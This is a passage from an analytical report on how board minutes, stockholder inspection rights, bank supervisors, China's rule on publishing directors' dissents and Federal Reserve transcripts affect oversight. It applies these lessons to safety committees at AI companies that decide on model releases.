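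This ruling carries more weight on the facts than the Delaware ones because it followed a full trial. Minutes are not conclusive in Australia, so the directors could bring evidence to contradict them. But the trial took place more than seven years after the meeting, when the minutes were far more reliable than anyone's memory. If a director had argued against the announcement in February and then helped approve uncorrected minutes in April, that approval would have been strong evidence against the director's account.

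Two directors had joined the meeting by telephone from the United States and said they never received the draft. The trial judge held that they should have asked for a copy or abstained. Members of a safety committee who receive a test report an hour before the vote are in a similar position, and have good reason to abstain and ask that the minutes record why they abstained.

### What stockholders can obtain since 2025

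Stockholders can compare minutes with events only if they can get the minutes. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives them a right to inspect a company's books and records, but the state's legislature narrowed that right in March 2025. The old version did not define "books and records". Courts usually ordered companies to produce formal board papers, but sometimes added emails and text messages. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court gave a stockholder access to emails at the software company Palantir because there was evidence that the company conducted corporate business by email.

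The amended section contains a list. The law firm Goodwin sets out what is on it:

- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took;
- materials provided to the board or a committee in connection with those actions;
- the charter, the bylaws and certain agreements with stockholders;
- minutes of stockholder meetings, general communications to stockholders and annual financial statements, each for the past three years;
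- questionnaires on the independence of directors and officers.

Emails between directors are not on the list. Stockholders must also describe precisely what they want and why, and those investigating misconduct still need a "credible basis" for their suspicion. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues) describes this as the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. In 2025 one judge accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources, because they came from reputable publications. That demand predated the amendment, but if judges keep the same approach, a well-sourced article about rushed safety tests could be enough to give stockholders access to an AI company's minutes.

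If a company lacks core records, such as minutes of its board and committee meetings, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". To obtain any other records outside the list, a stockholder must show a "compelling need" for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential.

The first decision on the new rules came in December 2025, in *Moran v. Unation*. The company's former chief executive, who was also its largest stockholder, alleged that it had denied him financial and governance information. The court inferred that the core records might not exist and ordered the company to produce equivalents, which it defined as documents from which a reasonable person could learn substantially the same things. It also granted his request for additional records. But A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting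 Amended Section 220* notes that the company never appeared in court, so nobody argued against his requests.

Few other rulings had followed by the summer of 2026. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, in *New Day, New Rules*, put this down to a long constitutional challenge to a part of the same legislation that did not concern Section 220. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected that challenge in February 2026.

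Under the new rules, the form of a dissent can determine whether stockholders see it. Suppose the member of the four-person committee who voted against the model's release writes a memo explaining why. If the company's board set up the committee and the member gives the memo to colleagues before the vote, the memo should count as material provided in connection with the decision. If the member instead emails the same text to one colleague that evening, a stockholder would have to show a compelling need to see it. An objection raised in a staff body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not on the list unless someone passes it to the board or one of its committees.

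A company takes a risk if it keeps very brief minutes to shield its emails from stockholders. The *Moran* court noted that when minutes exist, the statute forbids an order for their functional equivalents, so a one-line entry could be enough to protect the emails. But a stockholder could argue that the lack of detail itself creates a compelling need for them. The courts have not settled how much detail minutes must contain to avoid creating such a need.

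The amendment may also weaken the inference Zurn drew in 2021, that facts missing from the documents did not exist. That inference made sense when Boeing had produced 630,000 pages, but a judge has less reason to draw it if a company hands over only 200 pages of minutes and presentations. However, directors who know that stockholders will see little besides the minutes have more reason to record their safety efforts in them.

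### How much to write down

Company lawyers have traditionally advised boards to keep minutes short and not to attribute remarks to individual directors. They worry that a secretary will misreport a complicated discussion, that a hostile lawyer will quote one blunt remark out of context, and that directors will speak less freely if the minutes name them. James Hardie shows how much harm a wrong entry can do. The 95 pages in the second Boeing case show how readily stockholders will turn detailed records into accusations, though that attempt failed.

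The Delaware rulings have led lawyers to recommend more detailed minutes. Sidley advises companies to record bad news as well as good, the questions directors asked, and what the board or management did about each problem. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) adds that companies should document oversight in a form they can produce in response to a Section 220 demand. Holmes and colleagues recommend attaching important board materials to the minutes and warn that too many redactions can do a company more harm than good.

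Much of this advice is compatible. Judges looked for evidence that a board had received safety reports, asked about them and followed up, and a secretary can record all of that without quoting anyone. A committee could write: "A member asked why testing had lasted only ten days. Management explained that the remaining tests would not affect the release decision and agreed to report the results within two weeks." This short entry would give the directors far better evidence of oversight than "the committee discussed testing".

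It would do much less for a dissenter, because a reader could not tell who asked the question, whether that person accepted the answer or how they voted. Adding "Ms. Rivera voted against the release because she considered the testing period too short" would solve this. The lawyers' concern about candor is reasonable for passing remarks and half-formed doubts, but much weaker for a vote and a reason that the member has asked the secretary to record.

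Company lawyers also have a reason to want the majority's answer recorded next to the dissent, because the worst entry for the majority would be a specific warning that the release was illegal, with no reply. The amended Section 220 lets a company require stockholders to agree that the documents it produces will count as part of any complaint they file, so the judge can read the answer along with the objection. This may push a majority to explain itself, but the secretary usually drafts the minutes after the meeting, so the explanation may be written after the company has released the model.

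## How bank supervisors use board minutes: Commonwealth Bank and Silicon Valley Bank

Stockholders usually see a board's minutes only after the damage has happened. Bank supervisors, the public agencies that check whether banks operate safely, can ask for last month's minutes even when they suspect no problem, and can order changes while the bank is still operating. If outside review of board records can constrain a board's decisions, it should be most likely to do so in banking.

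### What a supervisor can demand

American law lets federal examiners thoroughly examine all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Regulators of other banks have similar powers. Examiners can therefore read emails, which are not on the list of records that shareholders can inspect under Delaware's amended Section 220. A bank can also give examiners legally privileged documents and still claim privilege against everyone else. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators require the information and documents they reasonably need, although it protects confidential legal advice.

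Examiners read minutes for signs that directors challenge management, such as questions about a report's weak points, requests for more information, deadlines and refusals. They can compare the minutes with the papers the directors received and with what the bank's staff knew at the time. Suppose internal auditors described a serious failure, and the minutes of the next meeting record only that the directors "noted" a summary. A judge might have to infer that nobody asked about the failure, but an examiner can get the full audit report and question the people who attended.

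The public seldom learns what examiners find. In a May 2022 letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) warned Silicon Valley Bank's directors that disclosing the letter without authorization could bring criminal penalties. The letter became public only after the bank failed. A dissent that reaches an examiner may therefore have an effect that stockholders never hear about, or it may have no effect.

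### Three red reports at Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank. Later that month the bank's supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), announced an inquiry into how the bank was governed. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) reported the results. The inquiry team reviewed the papers and minutes of the board, its committees and the bank's executive committee, interviewed directors and staff, and surveyed employees.

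Commonwealth Bank's internal auditors had issued three "Red" reports, their most serious kind, on its controls against money laundering. The second, in 2015, found that work on an issue from the first, in 2013, had not progressed because nobody was responsible for the process. The third, in September 2016, found that significant issues from both earlier audits remained unaddressed.

Members of the board's audit committee did not routinely receive these reports, and few except the chair asked for them. They relied on summaries that the auditors wrote and presented with the chair. The managers responsible for the problems did not have to appear before the committee, which described its approach as a "light hand on the tiller".

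The audit committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015 but did not formally refer it to the risk committee. The risk committee's reports did not reflect the seriousness of the problem until November 2016. Risk committee members who did not also sit on the audit committee could not recall receiving any Red reports on the subject. Someone who read only the audit committee's minutes might have thought the problem was being dealt with, because the committee had discussed it. The inquiry could see the gap in communication because it had both committees' records and could question their members.

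The remuneration committee's papers and minutes contained no detailed assessment of how well each executive had managed risk. Before the 2016–17 financial year, the committee had based executives' bonuses largely on general assurances from the chief executive and the chief risk officer. The panel also found no evidence that the committee had considered cutting bonuses awarded in earlier years but not yet paid.

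Early in August 2017, the committee proposed cutting the top executives' short-term bonuses by 10% for long-running risk problems, with further cuts of 10% to 25% for specific failures. According to Laker and colleagues, the committee already had enough information about the money-laundering controls to justify a larger cut. After AUSTRAC announced its lawsuit, the board reduced those bonuses to zero. The directors had known about the weak controls before the announcement, so they seem to have responded more to public exposure than to their own papers.

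Interviews provided information that the minutes could not. Directors and executives said the board had not challenged management enough, and described a somewhat "intimidating" environment in which a highly intelligent executive team gave reassuring messages. Some people at risk committee meetings thought the chair and the chief risk officer had already held the "real meeting" between themselves, which even perfect minutes of the official meeting would not have recorded.

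### A challenge missing from the minutes

Catherine Livingstone, the bank's chair since January 2017, testified in November 2018 before a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers like a court's. She said that as a director in October 2016 she had challenged management over its handling of AUSTRAC's concerns and had received assurances. According to AICD's *Final round of Royal Commission hearings*, the minutes recorded that management had presented a regulatory report and that "matters were discussed", but did not mention a challenge by any director.

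Rowena Orr, the barrister questioning Livingstone, asked whether she accepted that the minutes omitted "a very significant exchange". Livingstone accepted this but pointed out that she was under oath, according to the Reuters report *Australia's Commonwealth Bank chairwoman defends under oath claim she challenged board*. Orr then asked whether she understood that breaking the law on keeping minutes was an offence. Livingstone repeated that she had asked the question and explained that minutes do not usually record discussions verbatim (Hastie, 2018, *No evidence to back up Livingstone's claims*).

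Her explanation fits normal practice, although one sentence would have been enough to record her question and management's reply. The lawyers Murphy and Arora advise in *Board papers and board minutes* that minutes should at least record votes against, abstentions and important matters raised in reaching a decision. Livingstone's question did not concern a vote, so a rule requiring only that dissents be recorded would not have covered it.

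According to Murphy and Arora, the commissioner made no finding about the minutes. The dispute resurfaced in 2020, when Banking Day's *Tall Mohl tale plays at Livingstone* reported an email in which Andrew Mohl, a former director, wrote that he did not remember the challenge. The bank hired an outside lawyer to investigate the directors' differing memories. Bednall's *Internal investigations of highly sensitive issues* explains that lawyers for customers and shareholders suing the bank tried to obtain the lawyer's report, but the bank claimed privilege. Bednall adds that directors have since become more likely to check that minutes record their challenges and concerns.

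A fuller entry in the October minutes could have helped other directors as well as protecting Livingstone's reputation. The third Red report had reached the chair of the audit committee by September 2016. If the minutes had recorded who gave the assurances and what they were, instead of just "Matters were discussed", the other directors could have compared the assurances with the auditors' findings.

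Orr had better evidence on pay. She produced a letter in which the bank's risk officer told the remuneration committee that no risk issues justified changing the bonuses recommended for the year to June 2016. Livingstone agreed that the committee had known at the time about money-laundering problems and regulators' investigations, and conceded that the advice was inappropriate. Because the letter recorded a named person's clear opinion, Orr could test it against what the bank knew.

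### What Silicon Valley Bank's directors heard

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life sciences companies. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. The bank had put large, mostly uninsured deposits into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. When depositors lost confidence and rushed to withdraw their money, the bank could not pay them.

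The Federal Reserve, one of the bank's supervisors, published the review that April. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised the bank spent about six weeks on it. They had full access to the supervisory record, read internal communications and interviewed Federal Reserve staff. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the chapter on the bank's main weaknesses, also draws on the bank's risk reports and presentations to its board, but quotes no minutes. It is therefore stronger evidence of what managers told the directors than of how the directors responded.

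The risk committee of Silicon Valley Bank's board received reports that the bank had breached its own limits on interest rate risk, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew. The limits applied to the estimated effect of a change in interest rates on the bank's economic value of equity, meaning the value of everything it owned minus everything it owed. The bank was in breach for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. The board's own statement of how much risk it would accept did not include this measure.

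In April 2022 the bank's managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk. If a risk committee member had objected and the committee had sent that objection to the full board, the other directors would have had a reason to ask about the limits. The review mentions no such objection.

In a May 2022 letter, while Silicon Valley Bank was still operating, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's bank regulator wrote that the bank's board had not "sufficiently challenged management" on the risk information it received. They also found that the risk committee had not met privately with the chief risk officer and had relied heavily on the chief executive to assess that officer's performance. The letter does not identify the records behind these findings.

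The regulators gave the board until the end of August to write a plan for better oversight, including private sessions with the heads of risk and internal audit. They did not ask the board to change how the minutes recorded votes or objections.

### How long the supervisors waited

Supervisors had known about some of the bank's weaknesses for years.

| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
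|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Risk management needed "significant efforts" to match guidance | Rated management satisfactory |
| May 2021 | Basic weaknesses in managing credit risk, and continuing technology problems | Rated management satisfactory again |
| November 2021 | Six problems with how the bank managed its access to cash | Ordered the bank to fix them, but postponed its annual rating |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Ordered immediate attention to all three |
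| August 2022 | The same governance problems | Lowered the governance rating to "Deficient-1" |
| November 2022 | Unreliable forecasts of interest-rate risk | Ordered improvements and planned another downgrade |

The bank failed 16 months after the November 2021 letter and just over nine months after the letter about its board. It had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, triple the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to reforms, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

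The review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank was profitable and its poor risk management had not yet led to losses. A more experienced team took over in 2021 but was reluctant to downgrade a bank that colleagues had rated satisfactory a few months earlier. Supervisors also gave the bank credit for progress, even when it remained far below the required standard. The reviewers concluded that in May 2022 supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action that limited the bank's risk-taking or required an independent review.

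### What guidance asks boards to record

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends in its 2015 principles on bank governance that boards record their deliberations, including dissenting opinions, and make the records available to supervisors. Listed British companies follow the UK Corporate Governance Code or explain why they do not. Under the Code, minutes should record any concerns directors have about the board or management that they cannot resolve. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, counts board minutes among the evidence that senior managers can use to show they took reasonable steps to prevent a failure.

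American guidance focuses on how directors behave. In its 2021 guidance on board effectiveness, which examiners applied to Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve expects the boards of large banking companies to hold senior management accountable. In its standards for large banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects directors to question management's proposals and oppose them when necessary. Neither document requires the minutes to name a director who questions or opposes a proposal.

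In 2025 American supervisors moved further away from judging banks by their paperwork. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting formal criticisms mainly to violations of law and problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. In November the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not focus excessively on processes and documentation. This approach would make it harder for an examiner to criticize a bank merely because its minutes showed little debate.

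The Silicon Valley Bank case supports arguments both for and against this change. Supervisors criticized the bank's governance in detail but kept describing its cash position as adequate, so more attention to financial risk would have helped. But good financial results had also reassured them for years. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring supervisors to assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. A board that never questions management can be an early warning of such risks, because supervisors may notice it before the bank loses any money.

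### Whether the records changed a decision

Commonwealth Bank's board began to receive regular reports on serious problems only after APRA, the supervisor, criticized the bank's controls in December 2015, though the problems had been open since 2013. The auditors still issued their third Red report nine months later. After the lawsuit and the inquiry, APRA (2018) went further and accepted an enforceable undertaking from the bank, a formal commitment that a court can enforce, and the bank agreed to carry out all the panel's recommendations. By then the minutes and papers mainly helped to explain decisions the bank had already made.

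The inquiry had less effect on David Turner, who had chaired the board for much of that period. The other directors took a 20% cut in their fees for 2017 and asked him to return 40% of his. Turner disagreed with the panel's account of the board and returned nothing, according to The New Daily's *CBA chair refused request to take fee cut after scandal* (2018).

Silicon Valley Bank gives less reason to hope that records will be effective if someone powerful reads them. While there was still time to act, its supervisors concluded that the board was not challenging management. The bank responded by hiring more experienced risk officers, but it still took on more risk. In July 2022, two months after the supervisors' critical letter, it removed the last of its hedges against rising interest rates.

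Both inquiries began after something had gone wrong, so they reveal little about how often supervision works. If an examiner reads a director's objection and persuades a bank to drop a dangerous plan, confidentiality usually keeps the public from learning about it. Neither report describes a director formally voting against management on the issues that mattered, so these cases cannot show how supervisors would have treated such a vote.

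The two bank cases suggest that an outside overseer of an AI company, such as the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, would need both evidence and authority to act on a dissent. If a safety committee member objected that tests were too short, the overseer would need the test results as well as the minutes, and the power to delay the release. It would also have to use that power while the company was doing well and before anyone was harmed, which is when Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated.

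## What happened when China required directors' dissents to be published

Since 2004, China's securities regulator has required companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen to disclose publicly when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains. Bank supervisors, by contrast, usually have to keep confidential any dissent they read in the minutes. Public disclosure lets researchers study what investors, banks and officials did next, and what happened to the director.

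### The disclosure rule

Independent directors have no material business relationship with the company whose board they sit on. China adopted them from American practice in 2001, mainly to protect small investors from controlling shareholders. Most listed companies had a controlling shareholder, often the state, that could run the company for its own benefit. Independent directors make up at least a third of the board and serve at most two three-year terms. But large shareholders or managers often nominate them, so the people they are meant to watch can influence whether they get a second term.

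Since 2004, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) has required companies to promptly disclose directors' votes, the names of dissenting directors, the subject of the proposal and the directors' opinions. The rule was meant to give the market an early warning, according to *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016). Companies in the United States and most other large markets do not publish directors' votes. South Korea is an exception. Listed companies there have had to report outside directors' votes since 2001, but they do so in the papers for the next shareholder meeting, which can be months later, according to a preliminary paper, *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* (Kim and Oh, 2017).

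The Chinese voting data start when the rule took effect, so researchers can't compare them with earlier votes. The data can show what happened after a company published a dissent, but not whether publication made directors more or less willing to dissent.

### Directors voting on the same proposal

Jiang and colleagues collected the dissenting votes of independent directors from 2004 to 2012 and found 859 disputed proposals at 609 board meetings. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favor, and because regulators later treated abstainers as leniently as directors who had voted no, although Article 125 of the company law does not expressly exempt abstainers from liability.

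Only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented, and dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings. On roughly 70% of the disputed proposals, only one director dissented. Nearly half of the disputed proposals concerned either investments and restructuring or deals with related parties, such as a loan guarantee for a company that the controlling shareholder also owns.

Boards with outspoken directors may differ from other boards in many ways, and managers may avoid bringing dubious proposals to them. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared directors who voted on the same proposal. On 721 proposals, at least one independent director dissented and at least one approved. Differences between companies cannot explain why these directors disagreed. However, the method cannot explain why most boards had no dissent at all.

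About 34% of the votes in this comparison were dissents. The likelihood varied with the director's position and background:

| Director | Likelihood of dissenting, compared with others voting on the same proposal |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | About 3 percentage points lower |
| In a first term | About 5 points lower |
| More coverage in national newspapers (by one standard deviation) | About 4 points higher |
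| Lawyer or accountant | Roughly double the odds for directors from miscellaneous professions |
| Chief executive or chair of another company | About a third of those odds |
| Personal tie to the company's leaders, such as a shared hometown or employer | About 30% lower odds |

The first-term result suggests that directors hold back when they want management to reappoint them. Second-term directors had to leave anyway. They might also have known more, but industry experience did not account for the difference. Connections outside the company also seem to make dissent more likely. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards*, another study of Chinese votes, found that directors who were more central in the network of shared board memberships dissented more, although the effect was weaker for independent directors.

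### What investors, banks and regulators did

Ninety-two percent of the disputed proposals passed anyway. Independent directors were usually a minority on the board, and the chair generally controlled the agenda, so dissenters could rarely block a proposal. Jiang and colleagues describe dissent as "passive monitoring", which informs outsiders about a company but does not directly change what the company does.

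Share prices fell by about 2.0% to 2.6% on average over the 21 days around the announcement of a dissent, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. The fall was 3.0% to 3.5% at companies with few institutional investors, where shareholders had fewer other sources of information. These averages come from 120 cases in which no other major company news came out in the same period. Newspaper coverage of the company and the disputed issue rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dissent.

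Jiang, Wan and Zhao's 2014 draft covered one year less and had similar results from 770 proposals. It reported that 5.8% of independent directors had ever dissented and that share prices fell by 1.9%.

Banks also became more cautious. New bank loans to companies with a dissent fell by about 7 percentage points of total assets over three years compared with similar companies, from an average of about 27%. The likelihood of an official sanction rose by about 11 percentage points around the year after a dissent, from a base of 7%. In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of Ha Ci voted against deals with its controlling shareholders. The CSRC immediately opened an investigation, cited the dissent as the trigger, and penalized the company and its chair.

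Some of these reactions might have come without the dissent. Directors may vote no because they expect trouble, and regulators and banks could have found the same problem on their own. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the sanctions. But the Ha Ci case and the jump in press coverage on the day of disclosure make it likely that published dissents prompted at least part of the response. There is less evidence that companies changed their behavior. Their guarantees of related parties' loans fell in the year after a dissent, but over three years the fall was not statistically significant.

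### What happened to the dissenters

Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of dissenting directors left before their terms ended, compared with 7.1% of directors who had not dissented. But over the next three years, dissenters also gained an average of about 0.15 more seats at other companies than their fellow board members did. This gain went mainly to directors who had been little known.

Dissent also gave directors some protection from regulators. When regulators sanctioned a company, they penalized about 44% of its independent directors. Dissenting on a related proposal cut a director's risk to about 31%. Regulators also seemed to go easier on the whole board if any independent director had dissented, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. A director might therefore vote yes and let a colleague do the unpleasant work of objecting.

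In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna (2013) reached a bleaker conclusion after studying the opinions that independent directors must publish on certain decisions, such as executive appointments and loans to affiliates. Directors who objected usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticized management openly. They were then more likely to stop serving as directors anywhere, which cost them an estimated 10% or more of their annual income.

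Ma and Khanna found that 27% of dissents came in the 60 days before either the chair or the dissenting director left, although these periods made up only 4% of an average director's tenure. Directors dissented about nine times as often in these periods as during the rest of their time on the board. They were also more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them was gone. The 2015 version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* explains this as a breakdown of reciprocity: directors feel indebted to the chair who gave them the seat and support that chair in return.

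The pattern may also arise because a serious dispute can drive the chair or the director out. But if directors do wait until the end to object, many dissenters have little time left to press their objections.

Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, also found that objecting was bad for a director's career. They examined 10,142 published opinions from 2005 to 2010, of which 138 were not fully favorable. The directors who gave those 138 opinions held 1.59 board seats on average when they objected and 1.02 two years later. The average would have fallen even without the objections, because everyone in the group started with at least one seat and no independent director can stay at a company for more than six years. After adjusting for age, pay, tenure and other personal characteristics, Du and colleagues estimated the extra loss at about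 an eighth of a seat.

### Why the career studies disagree

Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained board seats elsewhere, while Du and colleagues found an overall loss of seats and fewer new ones. The findings differ partly because Jiang and colleagues counted votes, while Du and colleagues counted published opinions, which are separate documents covering a narrower set of subjects. According to the 2014 draft, 65% of dissents had no matching negative opinion. Directors who published their objections in an opinion may have been in sharper conflict with the company than those who only voted no.

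The studies also used different comparison groups. Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with other directors on the same board in the same year. Du and colleagues compared them with directors who had given favorable opinions at all kinds of companies, and did not adjust for the company's condition when measuring changes in seats. Companies that received objections were losing money on average, while the others were profitable. Directors of struggling companies may find it harder to get new seats whether or not they object. The comparison within a board is therefore the better test of the effect of dissent, although outspoken directors could still differ from their colleagues in ways that other companies value.

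Both teams found that a director who dissents at a company risks losing the seat there. Du and colleagues also found that when a director objected at one company, share prices at the other companies where that director served rose by about 1.5%, after adjusting for other factors. The gain was smaller where a controlling shareholder was powerful. Investors seem to value vigilant directors more than controlling shareholders do, but controlling shareholders often decide who gets the seat. Khanna and Ma (2013), summarizing their work, describe a dilemma for directors, who need a public reputation for active monitoring and a private one for being friendly to management.

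### Higher penalties and the Kangmei judgment

In March 2020, a revised Securities Law raised the penalties 17-fold for directors of companies that misreport their finances, according to *Exodus* (Beneish, Lu and colleagues, 2022). The next year, a court imposed severe liability on independent directors and ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical to pay investors about 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) for false statements. Caixin's *Reasons to Be Wary of Calls for Abolishing China's Independent Director System* (2021) calls the case China's first class-action lawsuit.

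Five independent directors shared the liability. If the company and the other defendants could not pay in full, three could each owe up to 10% of the total (about 246 million yuan) and the other two up to 5% each (Mak and Loo, 2021). Independent directors in the study by Jiang and colleagues had earned about 52,000 yuan a year on average, so 246 million yuan equals more than 4,700 years of such pay.

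Many directors decided the job was no longer worth it. *Do the unusual resignations of independent directors affect auditors' professional judgment?* (Zhang and Li) describes a "wave" of resignations after the judgment. *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* (Liao, 2021) reports that companies were struggling to replace those who left.

The most detailed evidence concerns the Securities Law. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang reports that directors resigned more often after the law took effect, particularly those at companies with a high risk of misreporting and those with more reputation to protect. The law took effect early in the pandemic, which could also have led directors to resign, but the larger increase in these two groups suggests that the penalties mattered.

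Directors often dissented on financial reporting before they resigned. In an earlier draft of the same research, Beneish and colleagues found that directors dissented mainly because they could not establish whether the company's reports were reliable. Yang therefore treats dissent and resignation as complementary signals of misreporting. A resignation alone might have a personal cause, so the two together give stronger grounds for suspicion.

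But greater fear of liability had driven away some of the directors most likely to notice a problem, and their replacements appeared to be weaker monitors. Three times as many companies bought liability insurance for their directors, despite much higher premiums. Two years after the law passed, new rules exempted independent directors from penalties in various circumstances. The fear of liability also didn't change who controlled the companies. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026), which covers Kangmei and two other scandals, concludes that concentrated ownership remains the main cause of corporate misconduct.

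### Disagreement in Israel and Korea

Open disagreement is also uncommon on boards outside China, so China's low rate of dissent might not be due only to a culture that values consensus. Jiang and colleagues cite Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), a study of minutes from government-owned Israeli companies, as showing that directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings. That is higher than China's 0.6%, but minutes can capture disagreements that a count of votes misses. Kim and Oh note that the Israeli directors eventually voted with management even after voicing a concern.

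Korea differs more in what happens after a dissent. Kim and Oh examined 43,622 proposals at large Korean companies from 2001 to 2014. When at least one outside director dissented, the board passed the proposal unchanged in only 27% of cases and rejected, deferred or modified it in the rest.

Independent directors held 53% of the seats on the average Korean board in the study, compared with about 35% in China. This probably explains much of the difference, since independent directors with a majority could block a proposal on their own. Delayed disclosure may also matter, because a director who wants to alert the public gains less from a vote that stays unknown for months. Korean directors may have been more willing to vote no when they knew that a proposal would fail. The comparison still suggests that dissenters need either enough votes to block a decision or an audience outside the board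 that can respond.

### The American rule on resignations

American investors normally learn of a board disagreement only through a lawsuit or a resignation. When a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement, a listed company must describe the departure under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to announce major events.

The company writes the description, but it must give the director a copy and a chance to respond by letter. It must file any such letter within two business days of receiving it. A director who wants the public to know the reason should state it in writing on leaving, because otherwise the company may say it knew of no disagreement.

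Investors in China can see a dissent while the director is still on the board and able to keep asking questions, whereas investors in the United States may not learn of it until the director has left.

### Applying the findings to AI companies

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so Item 5.02 now covers its directors. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said that going public "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A US listing does not require a company to publish its directors' votes, and Item 5.02 does not cover employees who leave an internal safety group.

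The Chinese evidence is of limited use to companies that record dissents but keep them secret, because shareholders, banks and regulators in China reacted to what companies had published. An objection in the confidential minutes of an AI safety committee cannot affect a share price or prompt an investigation unless someone outside the company obtains it.

Publication might also work differently for AI safety. Many Chinese dissents concerned accounting or deals that could take money from shareholders, so investors had an obvious reason to sell. A rushed model release could increase revenue while putting the risk on people who own no shares. Some investors might welcome the release and ignore the dissent, leaving regulators to respond. The CSRC already had the power to investigate when the Ha Ci directors objected. Publishing a director's full reasons could also be dangerous if they described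 weaknesses in a model's safeguards that attackers could exploit.

The findings on reappointment apply more readily to AI companies, because they depend less on share prices or Chinese law. OpenAI's management decides each year whether to reappoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, whereas Chinese independent directors serve three-year terms. If directors with careers elsewhere hold back from dissenting during their first term, employees whose main job depends on the managers who reappoint them may be even more cautious.

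Khanna and Ma warn against applying their results directly to other countries. They suspect that Chinese boards work harder than others to settle disputes before a vote, because they must publish any dissent. The published cases would then be the disputes that boards failed to settle. An AI company under the same rule might publish very few dissents, and outsiders could not tell whether its directors had agreed, won changes beforehand or given in.

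## Federal Reserve transcripts and whether recording changes what members say

The US Federal Reserve accidentally made it possible to compare discussions before and after disclosure, which the Chinese votes do not allow. For about 17 years, its staff kept nearly verbatim transcripts of interest-rate meetings without most of the speakers knowing. They found out in 1993 and soon realized that the public would eventually read what they said. Economists have compared how they spoke before and after, to test the common claim that recording a discussion makes people less candid.

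### How the transcripts came to light

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional Reserve Banks. All 19 take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting.

In 1976, pressure for disclosure led the committee to write down less of its discussions. Until then it had kept a long memorandum of each discussion that attributed views to named members, and released it after five years. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd 2016) reports that after a law student sued for earlier access, the chair, Arthur Burns, feared that the memorandum's mere existence would cause more legal trouble and persuaded the committee to abolish it. The public record that replaced it relied on phrases such as "a number of members felt". The record of the January 1977 meeting was 31 pages long, compared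 with 123 pages for the memorandum of a meeting a year earlier.

Burns also told staff to keep the rough transcripts they typed from tapes when drafting minutes, in case they had to produce memoranda after all. Staff reused the tapes, but nobody would authorize destroying the transcripts, partly because the scandal over President Nixon's recordings was so recent.

In October 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman who had long criticized the Federal Reserve's secrecy, called members of the Federal Open Market Committee to testify about their records. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, mentioned the transcripts on a conference call on October 5, but the other members seem not to have understood what he meant until a second call ten days later. Some were angry, mainly on behalf of predecessors who had believed they were speaking privately.

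The following month the committee agreed to release old transcripts after five years. Several members had suggested three years. Governor Lawrence Lindsey wanted to keep the transcripts secret forever and called five years his "26th choice". Greenspan and others settled on five because they thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against a freedom-of-information request. They had no evidence that five years would protect candor. In February 1995 the committee formally adopted the same delay for future meetings.

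### What makes it a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes people's circumstances in a way that lets researchers study the effects. Here, politicians forced the change, and it surprised most members. Transcripts survive from before and after the change, so researchers can read discussions that the speakers thought were private. The Federal Reserve published members' votes throughout, which helps separate the effect of publishing speech from the effect of publishing votes.

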